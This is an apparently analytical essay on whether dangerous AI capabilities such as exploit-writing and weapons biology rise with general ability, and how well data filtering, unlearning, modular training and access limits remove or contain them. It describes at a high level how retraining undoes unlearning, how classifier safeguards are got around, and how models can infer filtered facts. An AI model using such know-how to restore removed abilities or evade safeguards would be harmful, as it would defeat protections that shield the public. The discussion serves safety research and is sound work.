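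Ren and colleagues advise researchers to report how far any new safety test correlates with general capability. They also want safety research to concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve. Companies are already paying for scale, so properties that improve with it will improve anyway. Hazardous knowledge gets worse with scale, so by this reasoning it deserves more effort than most problems. Researchers who followed the advice would give more credit for removing hazardous knowledge than it earns on leaderboards now.

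If hazardous knowledge rises with capability, the easiest way to look safe on WMDP is to build a weak model. The weakest model for which the paper reports a capabilities score has only half a billion parameters, and a model like that would look safe on WMDP because it knows little about anything. A removal method deserves credit for lowering a model's hazard score while keeping the model capable.

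Readers raised other objections to an online summary by Ren and colleagues, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, but their developers may also have applied more safety research to them, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself did not improve safety. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would change sign even though the questions were the same. Someone could also choose which models to include to get the result they wanted. Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't measure how much scores differ. If all models score between 70 and 71 on a test, their scores can correlate perfectly with capability and still be too close together to be useful in advertising.

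In their replies, the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical place to start when deciding which problems will persist. That is reasonable for choosing research topics, but the correlations don't show that a developer who improves a model's reasoning must also increase its hazardous knowledge, because none of the 26 models was built to test that.

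Later work shows that such correlations can depend on the scoring rule and the number of models tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran tests of agent safety on up to 22 models. In one test, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was safe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 under the benchmark's official scoring rule but 0.16 under a rule that counts only how often the model recognises harmless records. Under that second rule, the correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18. WMDP's correlations are probably sturdier because they come from more models and point the same way in all three subjects, but they only describe how hazardous knowledge varied across a particular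 set of models and don't explain why it varied.

### Where did Mythos Preview's hacking skill come from?

Single models can help show what makes hazardous capabilities rise, because they sometimes improve much more in one area than in others. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" it to hack. They say the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, this is the clearest example so far of a hazardous capability emerging as a by-product of general improvement.

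Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws in widely used software. With a two-hour limit per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times.

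These are Anthropic's own accounts, but outsiders also found a large advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On a cyber index built from about fifteen tests, Epoch AI put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

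Sceptics suspect that Anthropic trained the model on hacking directly. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a computer can mark the attempts, and plenty of old software with known flaws is available online to practise on. A company that tests its models for dangerous hacking skills has already built the exercises and could easily train a model on them. Training on automatically marked exercises has produced sudden gains in other areas, such as competition mathematics, while making a model larger tends to improve everything moderately.

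At least one other developer used such exercises, since ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed some from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic had some too, but does not show that it did.

The sudden jump fits Anthropic's explanation better than it seems to. A working exploit takes a series of steps, and the whole exploit fails if any step does. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will complete the exploit in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. If general improvements raise its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the exploit in about 35 per cent of attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that steps are independent, which real steps are not. But they show how improvement on each step can produce a much larger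 improvement in how often the whole exploit succeeds.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a rival model, also came out in April 2026, and AISI counts the two models' jumps among the largest it has seen since it began testing. That timing doesn't settle whether hacking ability rose with general ability either, because the two companies might have reached the same level of general ability together, or both might have started training on hacking.

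Anthropic's statement deserves considerable weight because Anthropic, unlike the sceptics, knows how it trained the model. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental learning from security material. A model can learn a good deal about exploits from ordinary programming data that includes security fixes, even if nobody set out to teach it hacking. To find out how much this contributed, Anthropic would have to train the same model without any security material and compare the two. No such comparison for Mythos Preview seems to be public.

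Under both explanations, a model needs good programming skills before it can learn to attack a browser, and practising on hacking tasks only helps a model that succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. The explanations differ on whether general skill is sufficient. If it is, a developer of a strong coding model has to remove hacking ability or limit access to it. If targeted practice is also necessary, a developer can avoid much of the danger by leaving that practice out.

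Some evidence suggests that general skill alone is not enough to give a model hazardous capabilities. CyScenarioBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, requires a model to complete an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released more widely, completed 16.6 per cent. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, although both are large general models. But a model that scores zero may still be close to succeeding, because failing a single step can fail the whole task.

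### Why was Kimi K3 a weaker hacker?

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the opposite case because it did well on general benchmarks but lagged in hacking. AISI tested it together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each flaw has 16 ranked achievements, from reaching the faulty code to being able to run any program on the target.

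According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models and 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the top level for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models.

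If general ability and hacking always rose together, a model near the frontier in one should be near the frontier in the other. Kimi K3 is hard to use as a test of this because AISI and CAISI compared it with the most cyber-capable models, a group selected for the skill in question. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the US models were unnamed, so readers cannot check whether Kimi K3 matched them on general tests.

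Some of the gap probably reflects the usual lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Import AI (2026) summarises an AISI study in which two earlier open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since its average of 17 steps in the network attack is close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Scores jumped with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the months between, so a lag of about five months was enough to produce a very large difference. But the lag doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kimi K3 seems to have been less than five months behind on general tests.

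The Decoder suggests that the reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for hacking help, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could catch up with Claude in most subjects but stay behind in hacking.

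If this is what happened, access limits on one company's model also held back a hazardous capability in a competitor's, which is encouraging. Kimi K3 would then be an example of general ability without a matching hazard, as we would expect in the contingent world. But this is only an accusation, and the low hacking score can't confirm it, since a model that was a few months behind would also score low. A stronger test would be to check other subjects that Anthropic's safeguards block, such as dangerous biology. If distillation explains the low score, Kimi K3 should be unusually weak there too, whereas a general delay in hacking ability would give no reason to expect that.

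Kimi K3 may also have been better at hacking than its scores suggest, because conditions were not ideal for elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. In the network attack, each model could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the same limit in an earlier AISI test. A model that uses more tokens per step would reach the limit sooner, however skilled it was. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, so its average understates what it can do on a good run.

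Refusals can't explain the gap, because the evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Better tools would probably have helped somewhat. Cheng and colleagues mention that only one model besides Mythos Preview had reached the top of the ladder on ExploitBench's scoreboard in May. It did so for two flaws, and only with its developer's private software. But going from none of the 41 flaws to 20 would take a great deal of help.

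The most likely explanation is therefore a mix of a several-month delay that happened to span a sharp jump, a comparison group of exceptional hackers, some lost performance, and perhaps less hacking material in training, whether or not distillation was the reason. The case shows that two models can be much closer in general ability than in hacking, which counts against the simplest version of the deep world.

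The difference did not last long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, despite the deleted hacking data.

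## Can a hazardous ability be removed while the rest stays?

Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at hacking after Moonshot tried to remove that ability. Removal has worked better in biology, partly because researchers there started it earlier in training. Another likely reason is that dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, which a developer can leave out of the training data.

### Filtering the training data

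The most direct way to stop a model from learning something is to keep it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models shared one design and differed in which documents the team had filtered out, so comparing them shows fairly cleanly what filtering does.

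A training set of this size contains hundreds of millions of documents, and examining each one closely would be too expensive. The team first screened them using a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on hazardous topics. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. The strict version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, passed them to a small classifier and kept those it rated harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model.

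On multiple-choice questions about the hazardous topics, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no decline in the filtered models' scores on general tests of knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense.

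They then tested durability, which is how well a removal holds when someone with a stated budget tries to restore the ability. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Those safeguards wore off even when the team retrained the models for unrelated purposes, as a legitimate customer might, but the same retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that a better attack might succeed sooner.

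The models were also weak. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model could answer half of WMDP's biology questions. So the experiment shows that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but not that it would make a frontier model useless to someone building a weapon.

Filtering training data seems to work better for some hazards than others. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails on tendencies such as rudeness, which take no special knowledge. Hacking fits neither description well because it depends on some specialised facts but also on a general understanding of code, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

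### Finer filters and active suppression

A filter that discards whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text. It might discard an article about growing vegetables in water because of a single sentence on pathogens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hide only the offending words and let the model learn from the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

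Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to biology, and both filters had more effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects, so a model's leaderboard score would drop slightly if the leaderboard tested biology and otherwise would stay about the same.

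In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also train the model to be bad at medicine. They first remove the fifth of the text that looks most medical. Ordinary training steps adjust the model's weights to make the next word easier to predict. After every 50 of these, they take one step that makes the next word harder to predict in some of the removed documents.

The table gives results for the largest models tested, with about a billion parameters. The three middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at giving correct answers, measured as an increase in training-style loss. A good method has a high number for medicine and low numbers for the other subjects. The last column shows how much retraining each model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical text.

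| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Retraining needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Suppression took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as document filtering, and did only slightly more damage to the model's ability in biology. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest models, so the method appears to improve with model size. But undoing suppression still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text that the model originally trained on, so anyone who could afford to train the model could do it for almost nothing. The recovery was incomplete, however, because even after about eight times as much retraining,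 the suppressed model answered medical questions worse than the document-filtered one.

These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues report, but the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions on a narrow topic, while Glarou and Jaggi measured when it could predict ordinary medical writing as well as an unfiltered model that had itself trained only briefly. Calling a removal "durable" therefore means little without specifying what performance counts as recovery and how much further training is allowed.

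All filters depend on recognising the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford deliberately added mistakes to their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In larger models, a stricter filter partly made up for bad labels, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that works despite some of these mistakes. The developer reserves part of the network for the hazardous subject, allows text labeled hazardous to change only that part, and deletes the part after training. Unlabeled hazardous text also changed mainly the reserved part, probably because the network was already handling the subject there. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of ability in other subjects than filtering caused. But biology is a large, well-marked section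 of an encyclopedia, and exploit-writing has no such clear boundary within a collection of code.

### Unlearning

A developer can't filter the data of a finished model without training it again, which is extremely expensive for a large one. Unlearning methods try to take the knowledge out of the existing weights instead. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published one of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with WMDP in 2024. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations, and later layers of the network work from these. RMU adjusts the weights to minimise

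‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h stands for the activations in one layer of the adjusted model and h₀ for those of the original. The vector u points in a random direction, c sets its length, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the model. The part before the plus sign pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random noise. The part after it holds the activations for ordinary text where they were.

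Li and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Its average on MMLU fell only one point, from 58.1 to 57.1, but there was more damage in subjects close to the hazardous ones. The model kept most of its knowledge of general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, which a nurse or a system administrator might need.

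RMU scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, but its objective doesn't include deleting facts, which may well remain elsewhere in the weights. That would explain why retraining reverses unlearning so easily. When Rathi and Radford retrained a model after RMU, its medical performance rose steeply almost at once. Their best token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one. Their document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering over the safeguards they tested. It is therefore unclear how much more durable document filtering is than unlearning.

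A model can score well on WMDP, the usual test of unlearning, without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273. Without that precaution, a model could lose its knowledge of viruses and still seem to have kept half of it. A low score can also mislead, because a model that gives confused answers may still have knowledge that someone can recover.

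### Non-transferable learning

Computer vision researchers arrived at a similar objective for commercial reasons. A company that sells a trained model may want it to work only on the data that the customer has paid to use it on. In 2022, Lixu Wang and colleagues proposed non-transferable learning for this purpose. In simplified form, their method minimises

L(source) − min(β, α · L(target) · D)

L(source) is the model's error on the image collection where it should work, and L(target) is its error on the collection where it should fail. D is the distance between the model's internal features (its numerical descriptions of the images) for the two collections. Training keeps the source error low while increasing both the target error and the distance.

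The distance matters because a model could give wrong answers at the last step and still contain all the information needed for the right ones. Moving the features apart is meant to make the model process the two collections differently at an earlier stage. The cap β keeps the target error from dominating the training. If α is 0.1, β is 1, the distance is 2 and the source error is 0.2, a target error of 3 gives a total of 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4, and a target error of 5 gives −0.8. Past that point, a larger target error doesn't lower the total any further, and only a smaller source error does.

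Early methods aimed to make a model fail on the target images when it was delivered. But a customer who has the weights can retrain the model, so later researchers tried to make the failure last. In 2024, Jiangyi Deng and colleagues introduced SOPHON, which simulates retraining before delivery and adjusts the weights so that the model stays bad at the restricted task after it is retrained. In their experiments, retraining a protected model for that task took about as much effort as training a new one from scratch, or more.

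Hong and colleagues built a benchmark, NTLBench, because a method's inventors may not be the best people to find its weaknesses. They ran published methods on the same pairs of image collections and then tried to undo the effects. The methods could block transfer, but attacks could often restore much of the lost performance, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the methods are not robust enough. They think the field has often overlooked this problem.

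Applying the formula to hacking raises another problem, because writing exploits and debugging share many skills. A developer who forced the model to represent them differently could easily make it worse at finding ordinary bugs, whereas pushing apart the features of a collection of drawings and a collection of photographs does little harm.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is useful evidence because Moonshot tried removal on a very large model and reported results with and without the removal. In the in-house test Maier describes, the model receives a short hint and both the source code and the compiled version of a program, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses.

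The model scored 90.5 per cent with the security data and 81 per cent without it. Constantin gives 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Cutting the data therefore prevented 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point rise in hacking ability, or about a sixth.

Allowing three attempts makes the effect of the cuts look smaller than it is on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a score of 90.5 per cent would mean the model succeeded on about 54 per cent of single attempts, and a score of 81 per cent would mean about 43 per cent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the cuts noticeably reduced success on any one attempt, though this would matter less to an attacker who can keep trying.

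The effect may have been small because general coding skill supplied most of the hacking ability. The released model nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a model that can navigate large, unfamiliar programs has much of what it needs to attack them. If so, filtering security material more strictly would achieve little, and the developer could not make the model bad at hacking without also making it worse at programming.

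The coding scores don't fit this explanation perfectly. On Moonshot AI's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent and K3 scored 55.95. That is a gain of about 5 points, compared with nearly 48 points in hacking, even after the cuts. The two scales aren't comparable, and a small improvement in each step of a long task can greatly increase the chance of completing it. Still, given the difference, the model may have learned something more specific to hacking.

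The other explanation is that the filter was incomplete. A filter for attack tools and security exercises will miss many of the lessons about security in ordinary bug reports and patches. Moonshot also filtered late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of extra training, and Moonshot removed material only from the later stages, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start of training.

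Both explanations are probably partly right, but they have different implications. Moonshot, or anyone with similar resources, could test how much each contributes by training several versions of the model from scratch, each with a stricter filter. If the hacking score levelled off at a high value, general skill would be the likely cause. If it kept falling while the coding scores held, the original filter had missed too much. Every version would need coding scores, because the released model's good result on Terminal-Bench shows that it can program but not how much filtering reduced its coding ability.

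Moonshot hasn't published its hacking test, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or check whether the test's tasks resemble the material that Moonshot removed. AISI's results on simulated networks confirm that the released model is very good at hacking, although it did not complete the hardest network. Because outsiders can test only the released model, these results can't show whether removing the material weakened its hacking ability.

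Moonshot wanted only to keep open models from advancing the state of the art in hacking, not to make the model incapable of it. Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, the cuts may have succeeded. But the standard depends on what closed models can do, so a year from now it would permit the release of a far more dangerous model, as long as a closed one had become more dangerous still.

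### How a capable model can fill the gaps

Even if a developer filters all the hazardous information out of the training data, a capable model may be able to infer it from what remains. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a harmless example. They trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. No document identified the unnamed city, but the model could identify it as Paris when asked. Such inferences were unreliable, especially when small models had to learn complicated patterns, which suggests that removing a hazardous ability could become harder as models improve.

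A model may also need very few examples to learn an ability. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, which occasionally quoted a few words of French, and that this was enough for the model to produce some basic French. Their own filters worked better on larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse if a large enough model learned a dangerous subject from the few passages the filters missed.

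How much a model can infer depends on the kind of fact. Someone who knows geometry can calculate a distance that no map lists, but not a stranger's telephone number. Weapons biology probably contains many facts that don't follow from a textbook and that people discovered by trial and error in a laboratory. Software has fewer such facts, and an AI agent with a computer can test a guess about a program in seconds and learn from the result, even if its training data never mentioned that type of flaw. This is another reason to expect removal to work better for biology than for hacking.

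The easiest way for a model to gain knowledge it lacks is to read it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstract but performed well with it, as the unfiltered model did. They had not learned the hazardous facts but could still understand them when given the text, and a developer can hardly remove reading comprehension from a language model.

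Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did better on this test. Like RMU, it disrupts a model's activations when the text is about a hazardous subject, so the model fails even when the text contains the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore protect against different attacks, and models with both resisted a range of attacks better than models with only one. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

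This matters less if the documents are easy to find, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can give a model the right paper could also read it. That point is fair for answers to quiz questions, but less reassuring for a model that can read fifty papers, identify a disagreement between two of them and explain it to a beginner. Most of the danger then comes from the model's general ability, which filtering is designed to preserve.

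O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the filtered-out material with falsehoods, by training models on papers rewritten to contain incorrect biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from these papers to guess well.

### Keeping the ability and limiting access

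A developer that keeps control of its model can avoid most of these problems by leaving the ability in place and restricting who can use the model. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which could use it to secure their own software. Because it restricted access, Anthropic did not have to find and remove the model's hacking skill, or risk making the model worse at programming and repairing flaws.

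Choosing users one by one doesn't work for a product with millions of customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes a different arrangement for Claude Fable 5, a generally available model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, but most customers still get Fable 5's answers to most questions.

A company might prefer having a weaker model answer flagged requests to refusing them. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests but also flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. If the model refused them all, about 5,000 people with legitimate questions would get nothing. If a weaker model answers, those people still get some help, and the people who sent the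 95 dangerous requests get only what the weaker model can do. Because flagging a harmless request then does less harm, the company can use a more cautious classifier.

Access limits let a developer build a general model and still restrict hazardous abilities, because separate parts of the system handle the two tasks. Researchers can improve the model without worrying about which abilities to leave out, and it can compete on leaderboards with all its abilities intact. If the limits are too tight or too loose, the company can change them the same day, whereas correcting an error in a training filter may take months. But the model still has the hazardous ability, and the limits may fail. Rathi and Radford note that people have found cheap ways around even classifier safeguards, which is one reason they recommend combining filtering with other defences.

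Removal can also support access limits. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trains one model with several detachable modules. The main network does most of the learning from ordinary text. A small virology module switches on for every batch of virology papers and learns from it, while the main network learns from only some of these batches. After training, the developer can run the model with the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and without it for everyone else.

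The first test of the method used a small model trained on two million synthetic children's stories, with a module for each of four topics. Scores give the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same result, so 1 means no loss. Topics with their module switched on averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. In one example, switching off a topic's module lowered its score to 0.61, while filtering lowered it to 0.65. Both scores are well above zero, presumably because a story about a deadline consists mostly of ordinary English that the model learned from the other stories.

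Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The results were again close to those of filtering in the abilities the model kept and lost, and the lost abilities were about as hard to restore with limited attempts. This took one training run, while five separately filtered models would have taken five. They found the same pattern in models with up to 5 billion parameters, still far smaller than commercial models. Their cybersecurity material also came from research papers, so the result doesn't show that a module can isolate practical hacking skill from the rest of programming.

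Other researchers have suggested simpler combinations. Rathi and Radford propose that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. The company could make the complete model at a reasonable cost by teaching the filtered one the missing material, instead of training a second model from scratch. A filtered model can still use hazardous facts that it reads. This is a weakness of filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of it by connecting the model to a specialist database only when a trusted scientist logs in.

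All of these arrangements require the company to run the model itself, so none of them works once it has published the weights. A developer can supply a classifier with the download, but users can leave it out. The developer of a modular model could partly avoid this problem by publishing it without the virology module. But that would again remove the ability for everyone, including vaccine researchers, and the model's safety would depend on how hard it is to teach it virology again.

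## Do any venues reward containment or non-transfer?

Researchers can earn credit for removing abilities or knowledge from models. Since 2023, several contests have ranked entrants by how well they make a model forget something, and leading conferences have published methods for stopping models from transferring. But most of this credit has gone to work that protects private data or intellectual property, and much less to work that limits models' weapons or hacking abilities.

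### The first unlearning contest

In 2023, NeurIPS hosted what the organisers believed was the first competition on unlearning. The stated reason was the "right to be forgotten" in European law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A model trained on that data may still carry traces of it after the company deletes it.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to write programs that adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training photographs. The model estimated people's ages, and the premise was that some of the people pictured wanted their photographs deleted. The programs had to run in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. The contest attracted 1,338 people from 72 countries, in 1,121 teams. *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (toshi_k, 2024), by one of the winners,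 lists seven prizes worth 50,000 dollars in total. Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest, did not award the medals or points that its users collect to climb the site's rankings.

The organisers calculated each entry's score as

score = F × (accuracy on kept photos, relative to retraining) × (accuracy on new photos, relative to retraining)

F measures forgetting. To calculate it, the organisers made hundreds of unlearned models and hundreds of models retrained without the deleted photos. For each deleted photo, they looked for the rule that best told the two groups apart from the models' confidence in the right answer. If the best rule is wrong p of the time in both directions, the difference between the groups is roughly

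ε = log((1 − p) / p)

An error rate of 30 per cent gives an ε of about 0.85, and an error rate of 10 per cent gives about 2.2. The points for a photo halve with every step of 0.5 in ε, so the 30 per cent error rate earns eight times as many points as the 10 per cent rate.

The formula multiplies the forgetting score by relative accuracy on each of the two sets of photos, so an entry that kept 90 per cent of the retrained model's accuracy on both would lose 19 per cent of its score. The method with the best forgetting score pruned 99 per cent of the model's weights and lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

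A perfect entry in the contest would still have been good at guessing the ages of the people it had "forgotten". Models retrained without those people's photos got 85.6 per cent of the ages right, because they had learned about faces from everyone else's photos. The contest therefore rewarded removing the influence of particular data rather than removing an ability. A developer who applied the same standard to hacking could pass by deleting every document on a list, even if the model had learned to write exploits from ordinary code.

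Triantafillou and colleagues also tested the winning methods on a second dataset, of handwritten characters. With little or no tuning, some did better than older methods and some did not. The researchers consider this kind of reusability important in an unlearning method. A field that values general methods can therefore still reward containment, since a method may work on many datasets and models while making each model worse at something specific.

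### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval is an annual series of contests in language processing. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report on one that researchers from Amazon and four universities ran. They took two open models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and trained them to memorise 1,387 documents. Entrants had to make the models forget about half of the documents and remember the rest. There were three subtasks:

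- **Stories.** A language model wrote 393 short stories to stand in for copyrighted books. Real books would have made a poor test, because a model can also learn about Harry Potter from Wikipedia.
- **Invented people.** The 405 biographies in this group contained made-up telephone numbers, addresses and social security numbers.
- **Real people.** The organisers took 589 biographies from Wikipedia, all of them from the models' original training data.

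This contest was much smaller than the NeurIPS one. It drew more than 100 submissions from over 30 institutions, with nearly 70 people in 24 teams (26 according to the abstract Ramakrishna and colleagues later published). Entrants submitted programs, which the organisers ran on documents the entrants had not seen. Submitting finished models would have let entrants cheat by retraining the original model on only the documents it was supposed to keep.

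The final score was the plain average of three numbers:

1. The task score came from asking the model to complete documents and answer questions about them. With three subtasks, two kinds of test, and both forgotten and kept documents, this gave twelve results. The organisers took their harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one result is poor.
2. The privacy score was 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. Here an attacker looks at how well the model predicts a text and tries to work out whether the text is one of the forgotten biographies or one the model never saw. The AUC measures the attacker's success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and earns a privacy score of 1, while an AUC of 0 or 1 means perfect separation and earns 0.
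3. The utility score was the model's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

The table gives the five best results for the larger model, along with one that the organisers disqualified.

| Team | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
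| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

ZJUKLAB's model forgot what it should and remembered what it should, and its MMLU score was higher than the winner's. It came a distant second because of its privacy score. A score of 0.048 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.02, so an attacker could nearly always pick out the forgotten biographies. (The paper's breakdown by subtask seems to swap the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU, since the numbers next to YNU's name are the ones that produce 0.944.)

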